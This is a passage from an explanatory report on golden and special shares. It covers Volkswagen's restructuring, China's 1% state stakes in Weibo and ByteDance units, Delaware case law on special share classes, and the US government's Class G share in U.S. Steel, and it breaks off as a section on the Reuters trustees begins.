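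Under the compromise, Volkswagen aims to cut about 50,000 more jobs worldwide and about half of its models. It has no competitive plans for new production at Emden, Zwickau, Hanover or Neckarsulm after their current work ends between 2031 and 2034. The board did not decide to close any of these plants, but Volkswagen must present a plan for its European factories by the end of June 2027. The Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Volkswagen stellt Weichen für historischen Konzernumbau* reports that, according to the unions, the carve-out of the core brand is no longer under consideration.

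Lower Saxony's premier, Olaf Lies, who also sits on the board, told the state parliament that the agreement was no "blank cheque". In the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Lies sieht VW vor langem und schmerzhaftem Umbau*, he said managers had calculated the 50,000 figure from their cost targets and that it was not a decision to cut particular jobs. That leaves him room to oppose specific cuts later, but the state's votes can't create demand for the 500,000 extra vehicles a year that Volkswagen has the capacity to build in Europe.

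Lower Saxony is using money as well as votes at Osnabrück. Army Technology reported that, under a deal announced on 7 September, the investment firm Aurelius would take a majority stake in the plant in partnership with the state and convert it to make parts for air defence systems. The deal affects more than 1,200 employees and still needs final agreements and regulatory reviews, according to Evertiq's *Volkswagen's Osnabrück plant to be converted into defence manufacturing hub* (2026). By late November, the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Bulli und Rüstung?* described the deal as a sale to the state in stages. Lies now also wants defence work at the Hanover plant, alongside a new Volkswagen van.

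## China's special management shares in technology firms

In China's technology industry, the state usually takes a stake of about 1%, known in China as a special management share. By comparison, Lower Saxony needs a fifth of Volkswagen's votes for its veto. The Chinese state holds its stake in a Chinese operating company rather than in the parent listed in New York or Hong Kong. The stake typically brings a seat on the operating company's board, and often a say over what the company's websites and apps publish.

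### From state media to private platforms

The policy began with companies the state already owned. In November 2013, a reform decision by the Communist Party's Central Committee called for trials of special management shares in major state media groups that had become commercial companies. The aim resembled Britain's in the 1980s. According to the corporate data firm Sayari (2026), the state could keep some influence over a media company through a small stake while other investors paid for its growth.

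Officials soon applied the idea to private companies. The Irish Times' *China moves to take golden shares in Alibaba and Tencent units* (2023), a republished Financial Times report, dates its common use at private news and content companies from 2015. In 2016 the media regulator advised state groups taking these stakes to demand at least 1% of the shares, a board seat and the right to review content. According to Global Voices, the business magazine Caixin reported a plan to make popular video platforms sell 1% to 10% of their shares to state-owned companies, which would vet material in advance and have a say in investments and partnerships.

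Unlike the companies Britain privatised, these platforms had never belonged to the state, so China needed another way to obtain special rights, which licensing provided. The *Internet News Information Service Management Regulations* (2017), translated by DigiChina, require a licence for anyone who carries news online, including the operators of apps, microblogs and live streams. Providers that meet certain conditions must join the special management share system, on terms that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, was to set separately.

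Private capital may not finance newsgathering, and platforms that republish news must take it from outlets the state has approved. A licence lasts three years. The fine for operating without one is at most RMB30,000 (about $4,300), a small sum for a large platform, but the regulator can also order the service to stop.

The media scholar Angela Xiao Wu argues that many private platforms gave the state some decision-making powers in exchange for streams of news data, a key business asset, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Golden shares in Chinese platforms* (2025). The state meanwhile kept its majority stakes in the news media. As a result, the share has done more to bring the state into private companies than to serve its original purpose of letting private investors into state ones.

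### Investors own one company and the licences belong to another

Chinese law restricts or bans foreign ownership in many internet businesses, so companies that want foreign capital split in two. Weibo's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes this structure at the social media platform, which has 567 million monthly users.

Investors on Nasdaq and in Hong Kong buy shares in Weibo Corporation, a Cayman Islands company that owns a Chinese subsidiary, Weibo Technology. A third company, Weimeng, owns the main licences and the domain names. Weibo Corporation has no shares in Weimeng. Four employees of Weibo or its parent company, Sina, own 99% of it.

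Contracts give Weibo Technology control over those employees' shares. It lent them the money to invest in Weimeng without charging interest. In return, they pledged their shares to it, irrevocably gave it their voting rights, and granted it an option to buy the shares for the amount they had paid in. Weimeng also pays Weibo Technology for technical and other services, and these fees transfer substantially all of Weimeng's economic benefit. The Cayman company thus controls Weimeng and receives its profits without owning it. Companies that Weibo controls in this way brought in 85.9% of its revenue in 2025. Alibaba's *Overseas Regulatory Announcement* (2026) and the 2021 listing prospectus of Kuaishou, a short-video company, describe similar contracts.

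The state takes its special management share in the company that holds a technology firm's licences. In April 2020 the investment vehicle WangTouTongDa paid RMB10.7 million (about $1.5 million) for 1% of Weimeng, Weibo's licence-holding company. Weibo calls WangTouTongDa a "third-party minority stake holder", but Euronews (2021) reported that it belonged to the China Internet Investment Fund, which the CAC and the finance ministry had set up in 2016. WangTouTongDa gained the right to appoint one of Weimeng's three directors and to veto certain content decisions and some of Weimeng's future financings.

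The price implied a value of about $153 million for all of Weimeng. In 2025 alone, Weibo Technology recorded $652 million in service fees from the companies it controls by contract. A 1% claim on what remains after such fees cannot be worth much, so the state was presumably paying for the board seat and the vetoes.

The state's vehicle is also not a party to the contracts that bind the employees. It has not pledged its 1%, assigned its votes or granted an option over its shares. Weibo therefore cannot make the state sell, though it can buy out its own employees whenever the law allows.

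### ByteDance's Beijing company

ByteDance, which created TikTok, made a similar deal a year later. On 30 April 2021 its main Chinese company, Beijing ByteDance Technology, sold a 1% stake to a vehicle called WangTouZhongWen. BNN Bloomberg (2021) identified the vehicle's three owners as the China Internet Investment Fund, the national broadcaster China Media Group, and the Beijing city government's investment arm. ByteDance negotiated to keep the stake out of its holding company, which also owned the overseas businesses.

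The vehicle paid RMB2 million, or about $309,000. According to KrASIA's *Chinese government builds stake in TikTok owner ByteDance*, the Beijing company was then raising its registered capital, the amount that shareholders commit to pay in, from RMB10 million to RMB200 million. The price was 1% of the new figure, so the state paid only the nominal value of its shares, with no premium for the business ByteDance had built since 2012. Private investors valued the ByteDance group at more than $100 billion at the time.

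WangTouZhongWen could nominate one of the company's three directors. The seat went to Wu Shugang, a Communist Party official who had for several years run the CAC division that supervised online commentary. The Irish Times, citing company documents seen by the Financial Times, reports that he had a say over the Beijing company's strategy, investment plans, mergers and distribution of profits, and a vote on its three top executives and their pay. The other two directors could outvote him on some issues.

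Wu had much more power over content. The company could not appoint or dismiss its editor-in-chief, who acts as chief censor, without the approval of WangTouZhongWen's director. The clause the newspaper quotes is a consent right, like those in Britain's special shares, although it applies to the choice of editor rather than a sale and the newspaper calls it a right to appoint. Wu could also chair a "content safety committee" or choose its chair, and could call a board meeting at any time. His powers covered the news app Jinri Toutiao and Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart.

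### Alibaba, Kuaishou and Tencent

Less is publicly known about the other large platforms. The Irish Times noted in 2023 that the rights attached to many of the stakes were unclear.

| Platform | Onshore company | State-linked holder of about 1% | Known powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo | Weimeng (2020) | Vehicle of the China Internet Investment Fund | One of three directors; vetoes over certain content decisions and financings |
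| ByteDance | Beijing ByteDance Technology (2021) | Vehicle of three state bodies | One of three directors; approval of the editor-in-chief; choice of content committee's chair |
| Kuaishou | Its key onshore company (2022) | Beijing Radio and Television Station | Unclear |
| Alibaba's Youku | Youku Film & Television (by July 2023) | Zhejiang Yitong Digital TV | A director on the board; other rights unclear |
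| Alibaba's UCWeb | Guangzhou Lujiao (2023) | Vehicle of the CAC's fund | A new director joined with the deal; other rights unclear |
| Tencent | One or more subsidiaries (2023) | Unclear | Unclear |

Alibaba's *Overseas Regulatory Announcement* (2024) confirms the two stakes in its video and browser businesses as of July 2023. It identifies the state shareholder's executive on the Youku company's board as a Communist Party official. Alibaba also said it knew of no government shareholding in the listed parent, although state bodies could have bought shares on the market without its knowledge.

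Alibaba published its list of business units with state ownership after questions from the American securities regulator. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Discloses State Ownership in More Than 12 Business Units* correctly described a wider web of government stakes than previously known, but most of the stakes look like ordinary business partnerships. For example, Chinese state bodies owned 73.5% of two logistics companies and 20% of a health company that was not yet operating. The size of a holding does not show whether it carries special rights, and here the smallest stakes seem to matter most for influence over content.

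Companies apparently care which government body becomes their shareholder. In early 2023 Tencent wanted one from Shenzhen, its home city, instead of the Beijing-based fund, and executives at the streaming service Bilibili wanted one from Shanghai. They may have expected a city that benefits from their jobs and taxes to be easier to deal with than the national regulator. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that government entities had taken stakes in Tencent units during the previous year.

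### Would the share stop a takeover?

If a rival bought control of Weibo Corporation from Sina, the sale would involve only shares in the Cayman company, where the state's vehicle has no special rights. The buyer would also get Weibo Technology and the contracts that give it control of Weimeng. The state's 1% stake would be equally irrelevant if the parent merged with another company or its shareholders replaced the board.

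The state's rights matter more if someone tries to take control of Weimeng itself. The veto over financings might stop Weimeng from issuing shares to a new investor. The state would find it harder to block a sale of Weimeng's licences or domain names, because the vetoes Weibo describes cover content and financings, not sales of assets, and the state's nominee has only one of three board votes. At Beijing ByteDance, Wu may also have had only one vote in three on mergers.

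A buyer would still have the state as a fellow shareholder. The buyer could not acquire all of Weimeng without the state vehicle's agreement, and someone else could veto content decisions on the platform. That might deter some buyers, but BAE's 15% limit on foreign holders is a far stronger barrier.

Special management shares therefore seem mainly to be a way to supervise content. If Merrow, the hypothetical ferry company, had a similar arrangement, the state's director would approve whoever draws up the timetable, but the ferries' ultimate owner could still sell to anyone the law allowed.

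### What Beijing can block without a share

The 2017 news rules ban foreign-invested companies from providing online news services. A licensed company must go back to the authority that issued its licence if its main controlling entity, shareholding structure or editor-in-chief changes. The CAC can therefore review a change of control in the onshore company whether or not a state fund owns 1% of it.

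The government also has power over the whole offshore structure. Weibo warns investors that the authorities could decide the contracts behind this structure break Chinese law, and no court has yet tested them. A ruling against the contracts could cut the Cayman company off from most of its revenue, a much greater threat than any vote on Weimeng's board.

Takeovers of the parent can face merger control too. Companies must notify the regulator of a deal if their combined worldwide turnover exceeds RMB12 billion and at least two of them each have more than RMB800 million of turnover in China. Weibo alone had turnover of about RMB12.3 billion in 2025, so almost any buyer with a substantial Chinese business would have to do so. Since January 2021, foreign investors have also needed security clearance before taking control of Chinese companies that provide important internet services and affect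 national security.

Export controls let the Chinese government influence sales of businesses abroad. In August 2020, while ByteDance was negotiating a sale of TikTok's American business, China added personalised recommendation technology to its list of technologies that need an export licence. The government could then obstruct any sale that included TikTok's algorithm. The 1% stake it acquired in Beijing ByteDance eight months later added little or nothing to that power. ByteDance told the Financial Times that Beijing ByteDance had "no ownership, visibility or input" into its global operations.

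Unlike these laws, the share gives the state a person inside the company. Under the 2017 rules, a licensed platform chooses its editor-in-chief and reports the name to the regulator. ByteDance's bylaws went further and required a state nominee to approve the appointment. A director can also see how the company plans to handle content and raise objections at a board meeting, months before the platform publishes anything a regulator could punish.

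### Tighter control or a substitute for crackdowns

One view of why Beijing wants these stakes, presented by Oxford Law Blogs, is that they embed the Party-state's authority in private companies while other governance reforms reassure foreign investors that China is moving towards international norms. On this view, the stakes are a cheap way for the state to gain influence inside companies that it previously supervised from outside.

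The other view is that the shares replaced harsher measures. During the crackdown that began in 2020, the government blocked the listing of the finance company Ant Group and stopped the ride-hailing company Didi from taking new customers. Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown* points out that the state was taking stakes in more platforms as it eased the crackdown. A board seat might let officials settle disagreements before they lead to fines or bans, which would make the rules more predictable for investors.

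*China's golden tech grab*, an opinion article in the Oman Observer, suggests that a golden share might have prevented the investigation and delisting of Didi by letting the company and the CAC resolve their disagreement internally. The CAC had advised Didi to complete a cybersecurity review before listing in New York, but Didi went ahead in June 2021 and raised $4.4 billion. Within days the CAC announced an investigation, and Didi eventually had to leave the exchange.

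A special management share probably would not have stopped Didi from listing in New York. Didi already knew what the regulator wanted. The usual kind of share would also have put the state's director on the board of an onshore company, whereas the offshore parent was the one listing. That director might have been harder to ignore than a regulator's advice, but the share would probably not have included a veto over the listing.

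The government can still use its other powers against companies in which it holds these shares. In December 2021, twenty months after the state's vehicle invested in Weimeng, the CAC fined Weibo RMB3 million over illegal content, so having a state director did not protect the company from public penalties. China has also tightened its control over foreign listings. Under rules that took effect in March 2023, Chinese companies must file their plans with the securities regulator and cannot list abroad if the authorities decide that doing so may harm national security. These rules give the state a much more direct way to prevent a listing like Didi's than a board seat would.

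There is little evidence about the shares' effects. Angela Xiao Wu concludes that they eventually limited the companies' ability to benefit from global markets. ByteDance's behaviour is consistent with this. In 2022 its executives removed "ByteDance" from the Beijing company's name, renaming it Douyin Information Service, to distance the Chinese business and Wu Shugang from ByteDance's global products. Bloomberg also reported that Beijing's tightening control of technology companies had increased investors' concern and could attract more scrutiny in the United States.

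It is hard to measure how much special management shares reduce the value of other investors' holdings. Researchers could compare share prices before and after each deal, as Oxera did for European companies, but ByteDance is not listed, and its April 2021 deal attracted wide attention only in August. A listed platform's share price would also reflect the wider crackdown and investors' view of whether a state stake makes further penalties more or less likely. A price rise after news of a deal might mean only that shareholders preferred state control over content to the treatment Didi received, not that the state had loosened that control.

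The ByteDance documents better fit the view that the shares tightened state control, at least over content, because they gave an official new powers and took none away from the regulator. The shares may still have been part of a calmer relationship between Beijing and the platforms after 2022, but the government could have ended its crackdown without them.

### State money in AI developers

Chinese AI developers now raise a lot of money from the state. In *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*, Chen (2026) describes how state-backed investment has changed how technology companies are funded. TechNode's *Kuaishou’s Kling AI brings in China AI fund with RMB1.4 billion investment* (2026) reports a deal to bring a national AI fund into Kuaishou's video-generation business. The following month, 01.AI secured hundreds of millions of renminbi from state-backed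 investors, according to TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee’s 01.AI secures Hangzhou state investment worth hundreds of millions* (2026).

Neither investment is evidence of a special management share. The RMB1.4 billion in the Kling deal is 700 times what the state paid for its 1% of Beijing ByteDance, and a company that needs computing power could use that much money. The investor's identity is not proof either. By 2021 the China Internet Investment Fund had invested in the AI companies SenseTime and CloudWalk, but also in a trucking platform. Proving that a stake is a special management share would require finding the special rights in the company's articles or a shareholders' agreement.

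It is unclear whether any specialist AI developer has granted such rights. The best-documented cases involve platforms that distribute news, video or social media posts. Some of the groups that own these platforms also build AI models, but the state's 1% stake may be in a different part of the business. Alibaba's list of state holdings as of July 2023 included no company in its cloud division, which now provides computing power and services for its Qwen models. That division has changed substantially since then, so the list is weak evidence about its current shareholders.

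A listed AI developer would also have trouble giving the state special rights in the parent company. Hong Kong's stock exchange generally requires that special rights given to investors before a listing end when the shares start trading. Lasting rights would more likely be in an operating subsidiary, as they are at Weibo, so investors would have to look there.

The CAC may not need such shares to supervise chatbot output. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI services that could influence public opinion in China have had to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the regulator. A director appointed through the shares could still learn about a model earlier, or object to the person in charge of its safety rules. But a 1% stake in an onshore subsidiary is less suited than security review and export controls to stopping a foreign takeover or the transfer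 of a model abroad.

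## One special share under Delaware law: the US government and U.S. Steel

In June 2025 the US government obtained a special share in U.S. Steel, which, like China's technology platforms, had never been state-owned. Japan's Nippon Steel was buying the whole company and needed the president's permission. U.S. Steel issued one Class G preferred share that lets the president appoint a director, and the company's charter now lists decisions that need his consent. This required no act of Congress because U.S. Steel is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware lets a charter give one share almost any power.

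### A $10 share with the deciding vote

The leading Delaware case is about a share in Giant Food, a supermarket chain. Two families, the Cohens and the Lehrmans, owned equal amounts of its voting stock, and each elected two of the four directors. In 1949 the Cohens insisted on a fifth director who could break ties. The shareholders unanimously amended the charter to create a single Class AD share with a par value of $10, whose holder would elect the fifth director. The share paid no dividends, and the company could buy it back for $10 if four of the five directors agreed.

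The share went to the company's lawyer, Joseph Danzansky, who used it to elect himself to the board and served for 14 years without having to break a tie. In October 1964 he and the Cohens voted their shares for a resolution giving him a 15-year employment contract at $67,600 a year. The board made him president the same day by three votes to two. Jacob Lehrman sued, arguing among other things that a share with votes but no real economic interest was illegal.

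The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the share. In *Lehrman v. Cohen*, Herrmann (1966) explained for the court that Delaware's code allows stock that has only voting rights, and that it made no legal difference that there was just one share or that it cost $10. Directors can't give away their duty to manage the company, but shareholders can reassign part of it through the charter, because section 141(a) of the code puts the board in charge "except as" the charter provides otherwise. The court decided only whether the share was valid. It left open whether Danzansky, whom both sides had trusted as neutral and who had ended up with a well-paid job from one of them, had misused it.

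Delaware charters can also make a share's power depend on who owns it. In *Colon v. Bumble* (2023), the Court of Chancery, the state's specialist business court, upheld a charter that gave each share one vote, or more if a "Principal Stockholder" owned it. Anthropic's charter uses the same broad freedom to let one share elect a majority of the board. But a charter can't override the mandatory parts of Delaware's code. For example, it can't give directors permanent tenure or let only large shareholders inspect the company's books.

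### Control by contract

Ken Moelis tried to keep control of his investment bank through a contract instead of its charter. In April 2014, one day before Moelis & Company's shares began trading, the company signed an agreement with him and three of his affiliates. The board needed his written consent for 18 kinds of action, including borrowing more than $20 million, paying a dividend, adopting a budget, replacing senior officers and agreeing to a merger. The board also had to nominate and recommend his candidates for a majority of its seats, even after he held less than half of the votes.

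A pension fund sued in 2023, and Vice Chancellor Laster (2024) ruled in *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company* that the 18 consent requirements together violated section 141(a), because the directors could manage the company only as far as Moelis let them. The company argued that all contracts limit what a board can do. Laster answered that a supply contract or a loan is a commercial deal with an outsider, whereas this agreement rearranged power inside the company.

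Most of the same powers would have been lawful in the charter. Laster pointed out that the board could still issue Moelis preferred stock with special voting and appointment rights, and that the new class "could consist of a single golden share". He thought it was rational to forbid a contract but allow a share with the same effect, because a charter is more visible to investors and keeps private arrangements within limits set by the legislature and the courts. The visibility argument was weaker in this case, since nobody disputed that investors in the 2014 share sale knew about the agreement.

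Delaware's legislature soon removed the distinction for most new agreements. It amended section 122 of the code in July 2024, effective 1 August, according to Potter Anderson's *Delaware Corporate Law 2024 Year in Review*. Companies can now grant such consent rights by contract despite section 141(a), but the amendment did not apply to lawsuits already under way.

The Moelis case therefore continued under the old law. On 20 January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's judgment (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*, 2026). The court held that the fund had sued too late under the doctrine of laches. Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026) notes that the fund filed its complaint nearly ten years after the signing, and that the court did not decide whether the agreement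 was valid.

Delay can defeat a challenge to a voidable act, which stands until someone successfully challenges it, but not to a void act, which never had any legal effect. The Supreme Court therefore asked whether the company could have reached the same result by any lawful means. It could have put the provisions in its charter, so the agreement was at most voidable and the delay defeated the claim. Laster had observed that other routes were available, which pointed towards the reasoning the Supreme Court used to overturn his judgment.

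Five months later, Laster (2026) reasoned in *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc* that the Supreme Court had treated each of the 18 consent requirements as something a charter could lawfully contain. That suggests a charter can make even the board's core powers subject to one holder's consent. It also suggests a charter can require this consent before the board starts work on a merger, which earlier cases had left unclear. This is one trial judge's reading, in an opinion approving a settlement, but it helps anyone drafting a golden share with a long list of vetoes.

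### What the charter still adds

A veto is still stronger in a charter than in a contract. If a company breaches a contract, a court may award damages and let the transaction stand. In Delaware, acts that a charter specifically prohibits can be void, so a buyer who closes a forbidden deal risks owning nothing. One advantage of Moelis's contract was that nobody could amend it without his agreement. A charter must remain open to amendment, but it can require the special shareholder's consent, which achieves nearly the same result.

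Positive duties are harder to attach to a share. Laster doubted that a class of stock's special rights could include promises that the board will do something, such as fill a vacancy with a particular person's candidate. A drafter can put those promises elsewhere in the charter, as rules about how directors use their powers.

The Goosehead case helps explain why investors worry about such arrangements. The insurance company's founders and other early owners could choose nominees for most of its board and veto major decisions as long as they kept 10% of the shares. In September 2022 the company appointed the founders' 30-year-old son as chief financial officer, and its listed shares lost more than 21% of their value, or over $243 million, in a day. Investors may have disliked the appointment more than the rights behind it. Under the later settlement, the board can act without the early owners'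 consent if it reasonably decides that its legal duties require this. A golden share could include a similar exception, but directors could then cite it to justify ignoring the holder in the disputes for which the share exists.

### How a merger can delete the share

If Merrow, the hypothetical ferry company, were incorporated in Delaware, the state's code would give its special shareholder a separate class vote on any charter amendment that removed the veto over ship sales. But the code does not give that shareholder a separate class vote on a merger, which can convert any share into cash or stock in another company.

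Warner Communications used this gap in 1989. BHC owned all 15.2 million shares of Warner's Series B preferred stock. Time had bought about half of Warner's common stock at $70 a share and planned a merger that would replace the Series B shares with preferred stock in Time. Warner's charter required the consent of two thirds of the Series B shares to "amend, alter or repeal" any charter provision in a way that harmed them. BHC argued that the merger had this effect.

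In *Warner Communications Inc. v. Chris-Craft Industries, Inc.*, Allen (1989) rejected the argument, even though both sides had agreed for the purposes of the ruling that the exchange would harm BHC. In his view, the merger caused the harm by converting the shares, and the charter amendment that followed was a formality. He also noted that another clause gave the Series B shares a vote on certain mergers, which suggested that the drafters had not meant to give them a vote on others. Delaware courts expect a charter to state special rights clearly and will not presume them.

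Nine years later, preferred shareholders in another company won with much the same argument because their charter contained a few extra words. Avatex, which was in poor financial health, set up an empty subsidiary called Xetava. It planned to merge into Xetava, turn its preferred stock into common stock and rename the surviving company Avatex. The preferred shareholders would get about 73% of the common stock and the existing common shareholders would get the other 27%, but the preferred shareholders would lose their priority over the common shareholders.

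Avatex's charter required two thirds of the First Series preferred shares to approve any harmful amendment or repeal of its provisions, "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise". Avatex argued that nobody was amending its charter, which would disappear in the merger. Veasey (1998), in *Elliott Associates, LP v. Avatex Corp*, held for the Delaware Supreme Court that the preferred shareholders had a vote. In a consolidation, all the old companies and their charters disappear, so the word "consolidation" would have been pointless if the clause covered only charters that survived. The court did not overrule *Warner* but distinguished it because the wording was different.

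If Merrow's charter protects the special share only against amendments, Merrow's board could create an empty company, Merrow Two, with no special share in its charter, and merge Merrow into it. Each ordinary share would become a share in Merrow Two, and the special shareholder would get £1 in cash. The Delaware Code requires the company to notify every shareholder of the meeting, including those without a vote, so the special shareholder would know about the plan but might not be able to stop it. Merrow Two could then sell the ferries.

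The *Avatex* wording closes this route, and a separate consent right over all mergers closes it more firmly. The *Avatex* clause applied only if the change would "materially and adversely" affect the holders. A special shareholder is better off without that condition, because the company could dispute whether it has been met. Reed Smith explains that the statutory class vote doesn't protect a class's position relative to others, so the vote may not apply when a company authorises more stock that ranks above that class. A special share whose power depends on having a certain percentage of the votes also needs an express right to block new voting stock.

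### Why founders create the share before listing

The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq both forbid listed companies from disparately reducing the voting rights of existing public shareholders. Issuing new stock with more votes per share than the listed stock is a typical breach. The rule doesn't apply to unequal rights that already existed when the company listed, because investors could take them into account when they bought shares.

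A company that creates a golden share before listing can therefore give it the right to elect most of the board. If the company does this after listing, it takes that power from existing shareholders, and the exchange may object or even delist the company. A veto over a few decisions would probably be easier to add later, because the public shareholders would keep the same power to elect directors. Moelis & Company was already listed on the New York Stock Exchange when Laster suggested it could issue a golden share, so it would have had to satisfy the exchange as well as Delaware law.

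Directors who create such a share late also invite suspicion about their motives. Since 1988, Delaware's courts have required a "compelling justification" for board actions that interfere with shareholders' votes on directors or control. *Court bars preferred stock class vote* (Reder, Schwartz and Murphy, 2011) describes a case in which the Court of Chancery refused to let preferred stock vote as a separate class because its vote would have stopped the majority from electing directors. A court could treat a golden share issued in the middle of a takeover fight similarly.

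U.S. Steel avoided both problems because Nippon Steel was acquiring all of the ordinary shares, leaving no public shareholders whose votes the new share could weaken.

### The Class G share

Nippon Steel offered nearly $15 billion for U.S. Steel in late 2023. President Joe Biden blocked the purchase on national security grounds in January 2025, and Donald Trump had also promised to block it during his election campaign. The purchase went ahead that June after the two companies signed a national security agreement with the government. Such agreements are a normal result of review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), the group of departments that screens foreign purchases, but Holland & Knight (2025) describe golden shares as rare both in CFIUS practice and in the United States generally.

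The share lets its holder appoint and remove one independent director. A lawyer quoted by S&P Global expected the share to involve no equity and to be "just the hook to get the director". The vetoes come from a list in the charter, which Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* (2025) quotes at length. The list's main items are below.

| Decision needing consent | Limits |
|---|---|
| Changing the charter | Except as the national security agreement allows |
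| Changing the company's name, moving its headquarters from Pittsburgh or its legal home out of the United States | No end date |
| Reducing, waiving or delaying promised investment | Depends on the company getting its permits quickly |
| Closing, idling or selling the Granite City plant | Until 18 June 2027; temporary idling and emergencies exempt |
| Closing, idling or selling any other production site | Until 18 June 2035; same exemptions |
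| Not following the government's recommendations on trade actions | No end date |
| Buying a significant US competitor of U.S. Steel or its suppliers | No end date |
| Pricing steel on the spot market below 85% of a set average | Measured over rolling six-month periods |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick posted a similar list on social media, and Fortune (2025) reported that his list also included moving production or jobs out of the country. Lutnick called the share perpetual, but the most valuable protections for the plants expire.

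The drafters evidently learned from *Avatex*. U.S. Steel may not take any listed step "directly or indirectly by amendment, merger, consolidation or otherwise" without consent, and anything it does in breach is void from the outset. Nippon Steel therefore can't remove the vetoes by merging U.S. Steel into a shell company.

The investment clause requires the government's consent to delay promised spending. A consent right normally can't force a company to spend money, just as Merrow's special shareholder could not make it buy a ship. But Nippon Steel had already promised $11 billion of new investment by 2028, according to S&P Global, so failing to invest on time would be a delay that needs consent. The clause on trade actions similarly requires the government's consent to ignore its advice.

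None of these clauses mentions Nippon Steel selling its shares in U.S. Steel. The government could review another foreign buyer through CFIUS, and the charter would still apply under any new owner. The share is therefore a weak barrier to a change of control, though it strongly restricts changes in what the company does.

### The president by name

The charter requires the written consent of Donald J. Trump or his designee "at any time when Donald J. Trump is serving as President". At any other time it requires the consent of the Treasury and Commerce departments. The White House said that the share belonged to "whoever the president is", but Spotlight PA (2025) pointed out that the wording is specific to Trump. A later president would have to act through the two departments but could normally dismiss their heads, so the practical difference may be small.

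In a letter to U.S. Steel on 20 November 2025, Trump (2025) wrote, "I, President Donald J. Trump, hold the Class G Preferred Stock." He named William Kimmitt, a Commerce Department under secretary, to exercise the consent rights for him, and appointed David Shapiro, a lawyer in the same department, as the government's director. Both appointments last only while the men work for the government, unless Trump decides otherwise. Shapiro is called an "independent" director and is independent of Nippon Steel, but he works for the shareholder that appointed him.

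The charter is public, but Fortune's *United States Steel* reported that the companies did not release the national security agreement when the sale closed. S&P Global describes some of the agreement's terms, including a board with a majority of US citizens and an American chief executive. The charter refers to the agreement for exceptions to its rules, so an outsider can read the list of vetoes without knowing exactly how the government may relax it.

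### Granite City

The first reported use of the golden share came within three months. In September 2025 U.S. Steel told workers at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, that it would stop that autumn sending them steel slabs to process, though it planned to keep paying the roughly 800 employees. The Wall Street Journal reported that Lutnick then told the chief executive, David Burritt, that the administration would not allow it and that Trump would use the golden share. U.S. Steel reversed the decision on 19 September.

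The charter forbids idling Granite City before June 2027, and a plant with no steel to process is hard to distinguish from an idle one. The company may have thought its plan was allowed because it was not closing the plant or laying anyone off. As with Britain's special shares, the threat was enough to stop the plan, so no court had to decide the question. The threat came two months before Trump's letter named anyone to exercise his rights.

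That December U.S. Steel announced that it would restart a blast furnace at Granite City that it had shut down in 2023, citing customer demand. The golden share probably helped to keep the site open long enough for the restart, but it could not have created the demand. The clause prevents U.S. Steel from closing the plant for about six more months, until 18 June 2027. The same protection lasts eight years longer for the company's other sites.

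### A condition for a blocked deal

The best argument for the share is that it allowed a sale that two presidents had opposed. When Ian Lang kept Britain's special share in National Power in 1996, the shareholders lost a possible takeover premium. U.S. Steel's shareholders received a premium because the government's share came with the bid. The burden fell on Nippon Steel, which knew the terms and chose to go ahead. The government got a promise of $11 billion in investment, and the company's workers got several years of protection against closures.

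Putting the promises in the charter also makes them harder to escape than if they were only in a contract. Royal Mail's special share serves a similar purpose in Britain but covers much less.

This argument assumes that the deal would otherwise have failed. Trump could have approved the purchase with only a national security agreement, as presidents and CFIUS have done for other foreign buyers. Nippon Steel presumably accepted the share because it believed he would not approve the deal without it, and it could only have tested this by risking a refusal. A government that can block a purchase can demand terms that have little to do with security. The limits on pricing and on buying American competitors, for example, look more like protection for the rest of the US steel industry.

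### Discretion, politics and exit

The charter specifies which decisions need the president's consent but gives almost no guidance on when the president may refuse it. The clauses Techdirt quotes set no criteria for a refusal, no deadline for an answer and no requirement to give reasons. If the president doesn't reply, the company can't act. The European Court of Justice approved Belgium's special rights over its gas companies partly because a decision stood if the government didn't object, and a court could review a veto. The Court's test doesn't apply to the U.S. Steel share, which would probably fail it.

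Wide discretion matters more when a politician holds it. A president pays none of the cost of keeping an unprofitable plant open, may gain votes from it, and could delay an economically sensible closure until after an election. Techdirt argues that the arrangement gives Trump personal power over a private company's strategy. This is somewhat overstated, because his power ends with his presidency, but naming him in the charter does encourage the company to please him. Techdirt also notes that Senator Lindsey Graham had recently promised a bill to remove companies with Chinese golden shares from American stock exchanges.

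The US government also has no obvious way to exit the arrangement. Britain put expiry dates on many of its special shares, and ministers could redeem others for £1. The vetoes over U.S. Steel's name, headquarters and trade policy have no end date, and a president who gave them up would gain nothing and face criticism in Pennsylvania. The vetoes over plant closures do expire on set dates, so Nippon Steel knows when it can make its own decisions about capacity.

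### Stakes in 40 companies

The U.S. Steel deal came early in a much larger programme of government shareholdings. According to *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026), the government had bought into 40 companies by November 2026, in industries such as chips, critical minerals, quantum computing and nuclear energy. In August 2025 it acquired 433 million shares in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, much of which came from grants that Intel was already due to receive. The 9.9% stake made the government Intel's largest shareholder.

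Klaassen describes these investments as bids for control without an exit strategy. That fits U.S. Steel better than Intel, which said the government would take no board seat and would generally vote with the directors. The government has many special powers at U.S. Steel without any money at stake, but few at Intel, where it has billions of dollars at stake. It could also leave Intel more easily, by selling its shares on the stock market. The Class G share has no such market, so a president who wanted to end the arrangement would probably have to get the government to give the share up for nothing.

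## Special shares held by private trustees: Reuters and companies like it

Private trustees, as well as governments, can hold special shares. When the news agency Reuters floated in 1984, it gave one to a group of trustees to protect independent and unbiased news. The trustees now hold a successor to that share in Thomson Reuters, a listed company that one family controls. The Reuters share is the closest precedent for the share that a trust holds in Anthropic.

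### From newspaper owners to a £1 share

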